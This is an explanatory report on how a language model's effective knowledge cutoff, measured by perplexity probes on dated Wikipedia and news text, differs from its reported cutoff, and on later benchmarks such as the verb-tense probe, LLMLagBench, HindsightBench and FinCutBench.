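# Dated Data: how a language model's effective knowledge cutoff differs from its reported one

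## What a knowledge cutoff is and how the paper measures one

A large language model is a program that computes how probable each possible next word is after any stretch of text. For example, after "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully", the next word could plausibly be "blue", "green" or "clear", but not "refrigerator" (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025, in the textbook *Speech and Language Processing*). A model gets these probabilities from a fixed collection of text, its training data. During training, software compares the model's prediction with the actual next word and adjusts the model's internal numbers, its parameters, to make that word more probable. The parameters stay fixed after training, so later events don't affect them, though a user can still paste in newer text or connect the model to a search engine.

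A language model's knowledge cutoff is, roughly, the date at which its training text ends. Developers publish a reported cutoff, which people use to judge whether a model's answer may be out of date. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), six researchers at Johns Hopkins University, tested how reliable the reported cutoff is for this purpose. They compared language models with successive monthly versions of the same Wikipedia articles and found that the version a model matches best is often years older than its reported cutoff. The paper won an Outstanding Paper award at COLM 2024, a conference on language modelling.

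### The dates developers publish

Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that Anthropic released on October 15, 2025, has two cutoffs. Its specification page, *Claude Haiku 4.5*, lists a "reliable knowledge cutoff" of February 2025 and a "training data cutoff" of July 2025. A footnote in Anthropic's *Models overview* defines the first as the date through which a model's knowledge is "most extensive and reliable", and the second as "the broader date range of training data used". The training data therefore includes some material from the five months between the two dates, but Anthropic does not guarantee how much.

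Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), the document on training and safety released with the model, partly explains the gap. It lists public web text up to February 2025, as well as data from third parties, paid contractors, consenting users and Anthropic itself, for which it gives no dates. The newer material presumably came from these other sources, though Anthropic does not say so. The gap can also arise within the web text. Anthropic's Transparency Hub (2026) lists a knowledge cutoff of January 2025 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a larger model from the same autumn, but web text as of July 2025. A likely reason is that people keep writing about a month long after it ends, so web pages collected in July contain much less about June than pages collected a year later would.

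A reader who checks only one page may find only one of a model's cutoff dates. For Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's Transparency Hub lists February 2025, while its help article *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* lists July 2025. For Sonnet 4.6, the Hub lists May 2025 and the help article August 2025, while the overview lists August 2025 for reliable knowledge and January 2026 for training data. By October 2026, when Haiku 5.5 had replaced Haiku 4.5 in the line-up, Anthropic had cut the overview's comparison to one date per model and referred readers to the Hub for the distinction between reliable knowledge and training data.

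Other developers report cutoffs differently. OpenAI publishes a single date for each model, precise to the day. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Sol* lists February 16, 2026, and its *Compare models* lists May 18, 2026 for the company's most capable model but does not define "knowledge cutoff". Meta split its dates by stage of training. Its model card *Llama 2 7b* lists September 2022 for pretraining, the long first stage on bulk text, and July 2023 for the newest data used in tuning, the shorter stage that turns the raw model into an assistant. Alibaba publishes no cutoff for its Qwen3.5 models, so *LibEvoBench* (2026), a test of programming knowledge, leaves them out of its analysis by date.

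*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) points out that the cutoffs developers report are not meant to separate training data from test data, so they do not guarantee that a model lacks later information. The only strict upper bound on how recent a model's knowledge can be is its release date, provided the developer does not update the parameters afterwards.

The EU's AI Act now requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content in a standard format. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) has fields for the latest month in which the provider acquired data and for whether training continues on newer data after that. For web pages that the provider crawled itself, it also has fields for the first and last month of collection. These are all collection dates, so a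 provider could fill in every field correctly without revealing how old the text is. A page crawled in 2023, for example, may contain text last edited in 2016.

### The effective cutoff

Cheng and colleagues therefore define a model's effective cutoff separately for each source. For a source that exists in many dated versions, such as Wikipedia, the effective cutoff is the date of the version "most closely aligned with the model", whatever cutoff the developer has announced. In the notes to their published code, they describe it more loosely as the time at which the model's knowledge is most concentrated. One model can have many effective cutoffs, since its Wikipedia data may date from one year and its case law from another.

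"Dated Data" gives the example of a layperson who asks a model for tax advice. The developer advertises a cutoff of 2023, but the model reproduces the 2022 tax code, so the user gets outdated rules even after checking the cutoff. A more detailed announcement would not necessarily help. Some developers name the date of the Wikipedia copy they used, but that is only the date of the newest copy. Older versions of the same articles may have been included with the general web pages, which the announced date does not cover.

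This separates the paper from membership inference, an older line of research on whether a given text was in a model's training data. Most of those methods also use the model's probabilities, but they assume that the text exists in one version and that the answer is yes or no. For a Wikipedia article that editors have revised for twenty years, the answer may be yes for a dozen versions, and a user with a tax question needs to know which one the model mostly reflects. Later researchers have estimated models' cutoffs by asking them about facts with known dates. *FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this method from the comparison of historical versions in *Dated Data*.

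### The two datasets

The probe needs text with reliable dates. Dated Data uses one dataset from a source that editors keep revising and another from a source that grows as new text is added. It excludes books and other texts that never change.

To build WIKISPAN, the Wikipedia dataset, the authors took the 5,000 most-edited articles, leaving out 100 topics that had no article as far back as 2016. They retrieved monthly versions of each article from April 2016 to April 2023, which makes 85 versions per article, or about 425,000 texts. Heavily edited articles give the probe plenty of changes to detect, but rarely edited articles might behave differently. The dataset also can't show an effective cutoff later than April 2023 for any model.

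NEWSSPAN is a set of 27,500 *New York Times* articles grouped by month of publication, with 500 for each month from January 2016 to July 2020. The articles come from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that most training sets include. The series stops in 2020 because copyright concerns led Common Crawl to remove the newspaper's articles from its recent releases and stop collecting them.

WIKISPAN allows cleaner comparisons between months than NEWSSPAN. Its topics stay the same, so a change in the model's predictions comes from the edits. The articles in NEWSSPAN are unrelated, and one month's news may be harder to predict than the next month's. For NEWSSPAN, Dated Data therefore uses the point where prediction starts to get worse to estimate where the model's news data ends.

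### The probe, step by step

The measure of prediction is perplexity. A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a probability given the tokens before it. For a text of $N$ tokens,

$$\mathrm{PPL} = p(x_1,\dots,x_N)^{-1/N} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right)$$

The first form, which is older, takes the $N$th root of the whole text's probability, so that long texts do not score worse merely for being long, and inverts the result. *Formal definition*, a reference page on speech recognition, credits this form to Bahl and colleagues in 1983. The second form gives the same number, and programs usually use it. If a text has two tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, the text's probability is 1/16 and its perplexity is 4, as though the model had been choosing among four equally likely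 tokens each time. Lower perplexity means the text was more predictable to the model. Ai2's *Tracing knowledge cutoffs* (2025), an account of the paper from the institute that makes the OLMo models, calls perplexity a measure of how "surprised" a model is.

If a training set contains the March 2020 version of the article on Liverpool, training makes that version's wording more probable. The 2017 version has sentences that editors have since rewritten, and the 2022 version has sentences that were not in the training data, so both should have higher perplexity. Plotted by month, perplexity should fall towards March 2020 and rise after it. The curve for one article is noisy, so *Dated Data* combines the curves for thousands.

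For each monthly version, Dated Data computes perplexity over the first 512 tokens of a Wikipedia article, or the first 256 of a news article, since news articles are shorter. Edits further down a long Wikipedia article therefore don't affect the measurement. Within each month, the paper then discards the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5% of the perplexities to limit the effect of accidents, such as an article that turned into a redirect for a single month and so has almost no text. With 5,000 articles, this removes 125 at each end. The paper averages the remaining 4,750 to get one number per month.

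These monthly averages are not comparable between unrelated models, which differ in training and data. So the authors rescale them. If $P_m$ is the average for month $m$, the relative perplexity is

$$R_m = \frac{P_m - P_{\min}}{P_{\max} - P_{\min}}$$

where $P_{\min}$ and $P_{\max}$ are the model's lowest and highest monthly averages over the whole period. The lowest month becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. An invented example with five months:

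| Month (invented) | Average perplexity | Minus the lowest (8.0) | Divided by the range (2.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 9.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| February | 8.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| March | 8.0 | 0.0 | 0 |
| April | 8.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| May | 10.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

The effective cutoff is March. Rescaling did not change this, because subtracting the same number from every month and dividing by the same positive number cannot change which month is lowest. But rescaling does remove the depth of the dip. A second invented model with averages of 8.010, 8.004, 8.000, 8.006 and 8.020 would have exactly the same relative perplexities, although it hardly distinguishes the months. Judging how meaningful a minimum is therefore requires the raw values, which Cheng and colleagues have released for the Wikipedia articles as average negative log probabilities (the exponent in the formula above).

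Dated Data notes that the low point is not always sharp and that the effective cutoff "should be interpreted as a distribution over time". For example, if a training set has copies of the same article from 2018, 2019 and 2020, no single month is the right answer, and the curve will have a broad trough whose lowest point could depend on small differences. "Distribution" is a loose word here, since relative perplexities are not probabilities and do not add up to one. In practice, interpreting the cutoff this way means looking at the whole trough and using the lowest month as a label for it.

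### What the probe needs, and how stable it is

Anyone who has the model's token probabilities and a source in dated versions can run the probe. It doesn't require the training data, which is the method's main attraction, because many developers keep theirs secret. The probe doesn't work on a service that returns only finished text. The authors searched several open training sets, but only to check and explain their results. They also probed three models whose training data is closed, Gemma, LLaMA-2 and Mistral, and put those results in an appendix. Marc Marone, one of the authors, told Ai2 that the team could not verify those results as it could for OLMo.

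To check whether its results are stable, *Dated Data* repeats the Wikipedia measurement on models of different sizes from the same family. It uses five models from Pythia, a family built for research, with 460 million to 12 billion parameters, and three of Meta's LLaMA models, with 7, 13 and 65 billion. The smaller models had more uneven curves, but within each family the low point fell at the same date. Models in a family learn from the same text, so this is the expected result if the date comes from the data.

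Dated Data also tested how many documents the method needs. This matters to someone who wants to probe a tax code or a set of medical guidelines, where 5,000 documents with full version histories may not exist. The test used LLaMA, OLMo and RedPajamas (an open imitation of LLaMA), and reduced the number of articles from 5,000 to 2,500, 1,000, 500, 250, 100 and 50. The effective cutoffs agreed with the full results down to 100 articles. At 50 the trends became less consistent, probably because an average over so few articles varies too much. These were heavily edited Wikipedia articles, and a source that changes more slowly might need more documents.

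*Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) rebuilt WIKISPAN with the public code and ran the published probe on five models that Cheng and colleagues had not covered.

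## What the probe found, and why models lag their cutoffs

Cheng and colleagues ran the Wikipedia probe on eight models or model families whose training data is public or at least documented. Three were trained only on the Pile, an open training set from 2020, and they matched the Wikipedia copy in it. Most of the others matched versions from around 2019 or early 2020, even when their developers had added a Wikipedia copy from 2022 or 2023.

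| Model | Wikipedia copy added by the developer | Last Common Crawl dump | Effective cutoff for Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, GPT-Neo, GPT-J | March 2020 | 2020 | March 2020 |
| FalconRW | none | February 2023 | about January 2020 |
| LLaMA | August 2022 | 2020 | a few months before RedPajama's |
| RedPajama | March 2023 | January 2023 | mid-2019 |
| OLMo | March 2023 | June 2023 | early 2020 |

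Some of these dates were read off a curve. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* puts the curve's low point at June 2019 for RedPajama and at February or March 2020 for OLMo.

### Results by training set

The Pile combines 22 sources in about 800 gigabytes of text. One source is a copy of Wikipedia from March 2020, which the Pile's makers included three times to give it more weight. The Pile also includes only 22 of the 3,679 available chunks of Common Crawl. Pythia, GPT-Neo and GPT-J all have a noticeable drop in perplexity around March 2020.

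FalconRW was trained only on RefinedWeb, a set of web pages that Common Crawl collected between 2008 and February 2023. RefinedWeb's makers excluded wikipedia.org so that developers could add a clean copy of Wikipedia separately. FalconRW's perplexity is still low for Wikipedia versions from late 2019 to early 2021, with a minimum around January 2020. This is because other websites republish Wikipedia articles, and RefinedWeb kept those pages. A list of excluded sites is therefore not enough to tell which texts a model has learned.

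RedPajama, LLaMA and OLMo each combine several Common Crawl dumps with C4, a heavily filtered version of the April 2019 dump. The gap between a model's Wikipedia copy and its effective cutoff is largest for RedPajama, at nearly four years, and is about three years for OLMo. Cheng and colleagues attribute the differences among the three models to their dumps. LLaMA uses five from 2017 to 2020, RedPajama uses five from 2019 to 2023, and OLMo uses twenty, so its cutoff is the latest. C4 shifts all three effective cutoffs towards April 2019.

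The lag disappears for *New York Times* articles. The news dataset ends in July 2020, so *Dated Data* tests it only on models whose Common Crawl data ends before 2021. Perplexity starts to rise in early 2020, when the Pile's last dump ends. Wikipedia probably differs because old and new versions of an article contain competing wordings of the same sentence, while an old news article doesn't compete with a new one. The test can't show whether models with newer data, such as OLMo, would do as well on news.

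Dated Data could not verify its readings for the closed models, but among them Llama 2 and Mistral also appear to have much earlier effective cutoffs for Wikipedia than their developers' dates suggest. Gemma, which Google released in early 2024, appears to match Wikipedia versions from roughly 2021.

### Searching the training data

To find the cause, the authors searched the open training sets, nearly 4 trillion tokens in all, for text resembling their Wikipedia articles. They expected perplexity to be lowest for the months whose article versions were most common in the data.

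For each article, the authors used the first 512 words as a query to a keyword search engine, which ranked documents by BM25. This standard score is higher for documents that share more of the query's words, especially rare ones. They took the ten highest-ranked documents and computed the edit distance between each one and every monthly version of the article. Edit distance is the number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another. They divided this distance by the document's length and kept the document only if its closest version scored below 0.2. Each remaining document added one to the count for the month of its closest version. If several months tied because nobody had edited the article in between, each month received an equal share.

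For example, suppose the search finds a document of 2,000 characters that is 500 edits away from the March 2023 version and 200 edits away from the June 2019 version. The scores are 0.25 and 0.1. If no other month is closer, the document counts as a copy from June 2019, regardless of when Common Crawl collected it.

The counts were highest around the months where perplexity was lowest. In RedPajama's training data, over 80% of the Wikipedia documents were versions from before 2023, and most of them dated from around mid-2019, where the model's perplexity is lowest. Counting short sequences of words distinctive of particular months, instead of whole documents, gave similar results. The search can't find more than ten copies of any article, and it shows only a correlation between copies and perplexity.

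### Repeats that deduplication missed

Developers deduplicate training data because repeated text wastes computing time and makes models more likely to memorise passages word for word. The simplest method computes a short fingerprint of each text and deletes texts with the same fingerprint. A single changed character produces a different fingerprint, so this method misses near-duplicates. Cheng and colleagues found missed repeats in all three training sets they checked for them.

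RefinedWeb contains two copies of the article "Qing Dynasty" that share a long passage, identical except for its footnote numbers. The notes run from 147 to 153 in one copy and from 148 to 154 in the other. Presumably an editor added a footnote earlier in the article, which renumbered the later ones.

C4's makers tried to keep only one copy of any repeated three-sentence span. Two pages about the actress Natalie Portman differ only in whitespace, such as line breaks, but both remained in the data.

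A search of RedPajama's Common Crawl data found ten identical copies of a text about the actor Adam Sandler, although the dataset's makers had removed repeated paragraphs. The search could return at most ten results per article, so there may be more copies. The text lists films only up to 2019, so each copy biases the model towards a version of the article from around that year.

### Old pages in new dumps

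Missed repeats can make a model outdated because many of the pages in a new Common Crawl dump are old. According to Cheng and colleagues, a dump from 2023 contains many versions of Wikipedia articles going back to 2016. Wikipedia's own site always shows the current version, so the old ones must come from copies elsewhere that nobody has updated.

Later dumps can also collect the same pages again. Paris, Çelikkanat and Foppiano (2026), in *Measuring What the Crawler Sees*, describe Common Crawl as monthly snapshots of two to three billion web addresses. In their statistical model of the archive, fitted to website domains, a core reappears in every crawl and the rest changes. If a site with an outdated copy of an article belongs to the core, a training set made from twenty dumps could contain that copy twenty times.

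A small invented count shows how the old copies can outweigh a new one. Suppose a training set has seven copies of an article about a town whose mayor changed in 2020:

| Version of the article | Source | Copies | Mayor named |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Common Crawl | 1 | old |
| Mid-2019 | Common Crawl | 4 | old |
| 2021 | Common Crawl | 1 | new |
| March 2023 | Wikipedia copy added by the developer | 1 | new |

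Five of the seven copies name the old mayor. A model that had learned these frequencies would give the old mayor's name a probability of 5/7 and the new mayor's name 2/7. On that one word, perplexity would be 1.4 for the 2019 version and 3.5 for the 2023 version. Other edits would separate 2019 from 2017 in the same way, so the effective cutoff would be mid-2019, even though the developer's copy is from 2023.

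Near-duplicates contribute to memorisation at about 0.8 times the rate of exact copies, according to a 2024 finding by Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye cited in *Merlin* (2026), a paper on removing repeated text. At that rate, the two Qing Dynasty pages would count for nearly as much as two identical copies.

### Deliberate repetition

The Pythia models allow a more direct test of this explanation, because their makers trained them both on the ordinary Pile and on a deduplicated version. Deduplication removed the deliberate repeats of the March 2020 Wikipedia. Cheng and colleagues found that the models trained on the deduplicated data no longer had a sharp minimum in March 2020 and had an earlier effective cutoff. Without the extra copies, the older Wikipedia pages in the Pile's Common Crawl data had more influence. (*Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* lists March 2020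 for the deduplicated models too and credits Cheng and colleagues, but their own account contradicts this.)

This is the paper's best evidence that repetition causes the shift, since the two sets of models otherwise share their design. The comparison is imperfect because deduplication also changed the rest of the Pile. Deduplication may not fix outdated models, since removing repeats can move the effective cutoff in either direction, depending on which copies remain. RedPajama's effective cutoff was made earlier by accidental repeats of old versions, but Pythia's stayed on target because a chosen version was repeated deliberately.

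### How newer training sets handle repeats

These models and training sets all date from about 2020 to 2024. Developers have since described newer open training sets in detail, and they disagree about whether to deduplicate across dumps.

FineWeb, a widely used dataset, removes repeats only within each dump. Its educational subset spans 2013 to 2025, according to *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (Thomas, Block and Goldblum, 2026), so a page that stays online can appear in it many times. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), which presents a collection of state media articles with FineWeb's level of deduplication, reports that FineWeb's developers chose this level because models trained on data deduplicated across all dumps had performed worse. Keeping only the latest copy from each web address cut the collection's English articles from 79 million to 21 million, which means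 each address had appeared nearly four times on average.

Deduplication can delete updates, which is another reason to leave repeats in place. In *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) studied how to keep a model current by training it on one month of data after another. They built their training set from 114 dated Common Crawl dumps, from May 2013 to July 2024, and deduplicated only within each month. They reasoned that deduplicating newer months against older ones might remove an edited page on which a few key facts had changed but most of the text had not.

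Li and colleagues also tested the alternative by deduplicating each month's text against earlier months, with a reset every ten months. They measured how much worse their models predicted text from the current month than a model trained on all the months at once. In one of their training setups, this gap in log perplexity shrank from 0.027 to 0.024 on changed Wikipedia passages, but doubled from 0.039 to 0.078 on documentation for NumPy, a Python programming library. They suspect that code is so rare on the web that stricter deduplication removes useful examples.

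The same project independently supports the second cause. As the models trained on one monthly dump after another, they often performed best on a given month's Wikipedia text only after reaching dumps from years later. Li and colleagues suggest that Common Crawl's copies of Wikipedia may lag behind the site. If so, later dumps were still supplying the older text.

Other developers do deduplicate across dumps, and some have rules that favour recent text. *K2-V2* (2025), the report on an open model, describes removing near-duplicates across 99 dumps and separately collected sources such as Wikipedia. The software keeps a copy from the collected sources if the group has one; otherwise, priority goes to newer documents. The report notes that small groups typically come from one page, such as a staff list, edited over the years. This is the kind of repetition that made the earlier models outdated.

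Before comparing documents, the K2-V2 software also removes punctuation and extra whitespace, so it should recognize the two Natalie Portman pages as duplicates. The Qing Dynasty pages would be harder to match, because removing punctuation leaves the footnote numbers in place. The software compares documents by their overlapping sequences of 13 words. In the passage that Cheng and colleagues print, a footnote comes about every 28 words, so nearly half of these sequences contain a number that differs between the copies.

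*Olmo 3* (2025), the report on OLMo's successor, describes another large clean-up. Removing exact copies across the whole collection reduced it from 38.7 billion documents to 12.8 billion, which should deal with cases like the Adam Sandler page. The developers then removed near-duplicates, keeping the most recently crawled document from each group. But a page can be crawled long after it was written. If the crawler revisits an abandoned copy of a 2019 article in 2024, this rule keeps that copy instead of a better version crawled in 2023.

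The developers also split the collection into 32 parts, or shards, before looking for near-duplicates. *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2026) points out that software that works this way never compares copies in different shards. If documents are assigned to shards at random, two near-duplicates have a 1 in 32 chance of being in the same shard.

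Limited memory is one reason for splitting the data. *FLUX* (2026) describes deduplicating two dumps together with a single filter, and estimates that a filter for all 116 dumps would not fit in memory. Larger projects can avoid some of these gaps. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes one process for the entire training mixture, which first finds likely near-duplicates using little compute and then checks them by edit distance.

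Deliberate repetition has become more elaborate. K2-V2's developers repeat web documents according to how many duplicates they had, with a weight of 3 for documents with a few duplicates and 10 for those with more than 1,000. *FineWeb2* (2025), which covers languages other than English, uses a similar scheme after deduplicating each language across all dumps. Olmo 3's developers repeat the web pages that score highest for quality, up to seven times. None of these rules favors recent text. If a 2019 version of an article differs enough from the current one to be grouped separately from it, K2-V2's rule could repeat the old version many times. Olmo 3 still uses a Wikipedia copy from March 2023, although its collection of academic papers runs to December 2024.

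Both causes persist, though some developers have reduced the first considerably. Exact repeats are easy to remove, but near-duplicates still get through, and old text keeps arriving in new dumps. Closed developers may have solved these problems privately, but tests of current models suggest that old text still has a strong influence. *LibEvoBench* found that models did worse on recent versions of programming libraries, but only when the relevant functions had changed. It attributes this to how little code programmers had written for the new versions when the models were trained, rather than to the versions coming out close to the models' cutoffs.

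*ViAdminShift* (2026) tested models on Vietnam's 2025 reform of its administrative map, which merged many local units. When the prompt gave no date, 12 of 16 models gave only the old answer in 89% to 100% of cases for one group of absorbed units. Many of the models that defaulted to the old map had learned about the reform and could answer correctly when the question mentioned it. The paper suggests that models may default to the old map because older text is abundant, but it did not measure their training data.

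## Later tests of where a model's knowledge ends

The gap between effective and reported cutoffs is even wider in some newer models. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, a Stanford study from August 2026, ran the perplexity probe on two OLMo 2 models from Ai2 and three Llama 3 models from Meta. All five have training data up to December 2023, but their effective cutoffs for Wikipedia range from September 2018 to November 2020. The average gap is about four and a half years.

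The study adds these five results to eight from *Dated Data* and reports an average gap of 2.71 years across 13 base models (models before tuning). The gap is only six months for each of the five models trained on the Pile, but three to just over five years for the other eight.

Three of the 13 readings, those for the deduplicated Pythia models, are probably wrong. The study took their date of March 2020 from a graph in *Dated Data* that appears to show the standard Pythia models. If the true minimum for these three were a year earlier, the average gap would rise from 2.71 to about 2.94 years, so the mistake would make the perplexity probe look slightly more accurate than it is.

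### Dating a model by its verbs

The Stanford researchers also designed a probe that comes much closer to the training cutoff, with an average error of 0.85 years. They give a base model the words "In [year] there" for every year from 1950 to 2050 and record the probabilities of the next word. The most probable word should be "was" or "were" after "In 1960 there" and "will" after "In 2045 there". The estimate is the first year for which "is", "are" and "will" are together more probable than "was" and "were".

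The probe works because people rarely write about a year in the past tense before it has ended. The researchers checked this explanation on OLMo 2, whose training data is public. Its developers trained it first on a large general web collection and then on a smaller, higher-quality mix. The researchers counted which verbs followed "In [year] there" in samples of each stage's data and applied the same rule to the counts. This gave a current year of 2020 for the first stage's data and 2024 for the second's. The current year implied by the models' answers also moved later between stages, from 2021 to 2023 for the smaller model and from 2022 to 2024 for the larger one.

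A fairly small amount of late training therefore moved the verb estimate by two years, but the finished OLMo 2 models still match Wikipedia articles from autumn 2018.

The verb probe dates a model only to the year. Adding a month to the prompt reduced the average error slightly, to 0.75 years, but dated the larger OLMo 2 model to January 2029. Verb tense also reveals little about which facts a model knows. The researchers also asked the OLMo 2 models about the latest instance of 18 recurring events, such as which city hosted the most recent Summer Olympics. The base models gave the answer that was correct in 2023 in only 4% of cases, and in 81% they gave one that had been correct in an earlier year.

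### Why the perplexity gap is not simply an error

The figure of 2.71 years comes from comparing the perplexity probe's results with a date the probe was not designed to find. If copies from 2019 outnumber a single copy from 2023, the probe should return 2019, but the Stanford comparison would count this as a four-year error. The 2019 date is more useful for judging how outdated the model's answers are likely to be, but it is badly misleading about whether the model could have seen a text from 2023.

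A more serious objection is that Wikipedia articles may become easier or harder to predict for reasons unrelated to the training data. For example, if editors gradually add names and figures to the openings of articles, later versions will have higher perplexity in every model, and the minimum will shift to an earlier month.

The main reply is that the minima matched the counts of article versions that Cheng and colleagues found in the training data. Their models also had different minima for the same articles, which a trend in the articles alone can't explain because it would have affected all the models in much the same way. Such a trend could still have moved every minimum by a few months.

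This reply does not cover the newer results. The Stanford researchers did not count article versions in OLMo 2's training data, so the autumn 2018 dates, the earliest of all 13, are based only on perplexity. The objection also applies more strongly to the *New York Times* results, because the rise in perplexity in early 2020 coincided with the pandemic, which filled newspapers with unfamiliar words, and the test included no model with later web data for comparison.

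### News questions and sudden drops

The perplexity probe and the verb probe need token probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide. Other researchers have therefore asked models about dated facts and looked for the date at which accuracy falls. This report calls that date the measured boundary.

*LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński et al., 2025) tested 35 models on 1,713 questions about news from 2021 to 2025. One question asks who was fatally shot outside a New York hotel on December 4, 2024. The researchers selected the questions by hand from about 8,400 candidates, rejecting any that a model could answer without having seen the news, such as a question about the date of a holiday. Another language model scored each answer from 0 to 2 for agreement with the correct one.

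An algorithm then divides the date-ordered scores into periods with different averages. It adds a division only if the fit improves by more than a set penalty, so it can find one drop, several or none.

For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, it found one drop, in September 2023, when the average score fell from 0.72 to 0.19. Pęzik and colleagues list OpenAI's reported cutoff as July 2024, ten months later. When they asked the model for its cutoff, it answered September 2021, so asking a model directly is not a reliable alternative. Even before the drop, the score of 0.72 was low compared with 1.67 for xAI's Grok-4. GPT-OSS-120B may have learned some later news, but too little for the test to detect.

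Claude Sonnet 4's average score dropped twice, from 1.25 to 0.93 in February 2023 and then to 0.05 in December 2024. The second drop came a month before Anthropic's reported cutoff of January 2025. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that the first drop may mark the end of an initial training phase, after which Anthropic added a limited amount of newer text.

Their own results give a reason to doubt this. Twelve models from nine developers had their first drop in February 2023, and nine developers are unlikely to have all ended a training phase in the same month. The questions may have become harder at that point, or the developers may have used some of the same web data. Harder questions can't be the whole explanation, since models such as Grok-3 had no drop there, although a stronger model might have answered them better.

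Refusals also complicate the results. The prompt tells models to answer "I don't know" if they are unsure, and some developers train their models to decline questions about events after a stated date. Such a model's score could drop sharply at that date even if it had learned about later events. Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate rose from 29% in the first period to 47% in the second and 95% in the third, so some of its apparent loss of knowledge may come from refusing questions it could have answered.

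### Recall of market movements

In *HindsightBench*, Jia (2026) measured where models' memory of financial markets ends. Jia gave each model a month, with no other data, and asked which way the market moved. Each question was repeated 20 times to see how often the model gave an outcome. The boundary is the last month for which it did so more than 10% of the time.

A model that always guesses would appear to have knowledge with no end date, so Jia also checks the answers against what happened and assigns no boundary to models that do no better than chance. Three of the 15 models, all small, failed this check.

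The boundaries of the other 12 models ranged from December 2023 to October 2025. Seven of these models have an official cutoff. For five of them, the boundary came three to eight months before the official cutoff. One boundary matched the cutoff, and one came a month after it. For example, GPT-5.5's boundary was June 2025, but OpenAI reports a cutoff of December 2025.

Much of this is probably because the training data contains little text about the last months before a cutoff. A model may have seen those months' market results, but not often enough to recall them.

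Two tests put the knowledge boundary of Gemini 2.5 models earlier than Google's date of January 2025. Jia put the boundaries of both models seven or eight months before that date. Pęzik and colleagues found that the last drop for Gemini 2.5 Flash on news questions came in June 2024, seven months before Google's date.

Moving the 10% threshold to anywhere between 5% and 20% changed the boundary by at most one month for nine of the 12 models, but by as much as nine months for Kimi-K2.6. Changing how randomly the model chose its words moved another boundary by four months.

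### A gradual decline in financial knowledge

*FinCutBench*, from November 2026, has 9,000 multiple-choice questions, 200 for each month from January 2023 to September 2026. Half are in Chinese and cover the Chinese market, and half are in English and cover the American market. One question is which trading day in August 2024 had the S&P 500's lowest close. The model must choose one of four options, so refusals cannot lower its score.

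Li and colleagues first test whether a model's accuracy falls significantly over time. If it does, they fit a curve with three phases: a steady high level, a straight decline and a steady low level. With $H$ as the high level, $L$ as the low level, $S$ as the last month of the high phase and $B$ as the first month of the low phase, the fitted accuracy in month $t$ is

$$A(t)=L+(H-L)\min\left(1,\max\left(0,\frac{B-t}{B-S}\right)\right)$$

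Suppose accuracy is 60% up to January and 30% from April. The fitted values for February and March are then 50% and 40%, and the measured boundary is April. A program tries every permitted pair of months for $S$ and $B$ and chooses the pair with the smallest squared error. The researchers then repeat the procedure on 1,000 random resamples of the questions to see how much the measured boundary varies.

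For GPT-5.6 Sol, the boundary is June 2026, four months after the February date that OpenAI reports. The decline starts in November 2025, so a test that dated the start of the decline would have placed the boundary three months before the reported cutoff. June is also the latest month the method could have returned, because the questions for Sol stop in July, the month of its release, and the low phase must last at least two months.

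For Claude Haiku 5.5, the boundary is June 2026, the same month that Anthropic gives for both reliable knowledge and training data. But the model's knowledge starts to decline in October 2025, so it knows the spring of 2026 less well than earlier periods. In the resamples, 90% of the boundary dates fell between March and July 2026 for Haiku 5.5, and between March and June for Sol.

Accuracy could also decline because later questions are harder. To check for this, Li and colleagues gave the same questions to four Qwen2.5 models, which Alibaba released before the period covered by the comparison. These models' accuracy fell by 3.3 percentage points between the first four and last four months of the period, while Sol's fell by 46.8. *LLMLagBench* has no comparable check for its drops in February 2023.

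Small declines are still hard to date because a model with no knowledge can guess about 25% of four-option questions correctly. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy fell from 37.0% for January 2025 to 27.2% for February. The estimated cutoff of February 2025 matches Anthropic's date for reliable knowledge, but resampling mostly gave dates from July 2024 to April 2025. *HindsightBench* places the boundary in October 2024, within this range, so the two tests do not necessarily disagree.

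The date also depends on the topic. Haiku 5.5's boundary is March 2026 for broad market movements, June for industries and supply chains, and August for economic data and policy. The researchers found no decline for questions about individual assets. Sol's boundary is March 2026 for English questions about the American market and June for Chinese questions about the Chinese market, even though it answers more of the English questions correctly.

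Letting a model decline to answer can hide much of what it knows. On questions from January to September 2026, GPT-6 Astra chose correctly 53.8% of the time when it had to answer. When it could say that it did not know, it did so 96.4% of the time, and its overall accuracy fell to 3.5%. It was right on 98.4% of the questions it did answer. Some of the correct forced answers were lucky guesses, but guessing alone would have been right only about 25% of the time.

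### Whether the boundary matters for financial tasks

Li and colleagues also tested whether four models did worse on practical tasks for dates after their measured boundaries. In one task, the models sorted 30 assets into three groups by expected return for the coming month, using data available before that month began. Each model's score was the correlation between its groups and the actual returns, minus the same correlation for the older Qwen2.5-72B that month.

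For American assets, this relative score fell by 0.331 on average between the months before the decline and the months after the boundary. If nothing had changed, a fall that large would occur about 0.5% of the time. For Chinese assets, the score fell by 0.051, which could easily be chance.

The American result looks like lost memory. Losing remembered returns could explain why the four models lost their advantage over Qwen2.5-72B, but it does not obviously explain why they then did worse than that older model. Their average lead was only 0.047 before the decline, and afterwards they trailed by 0.284. Three of the four models also had only three months of data after the boundary, so unusual market conditions could have had a large effect.

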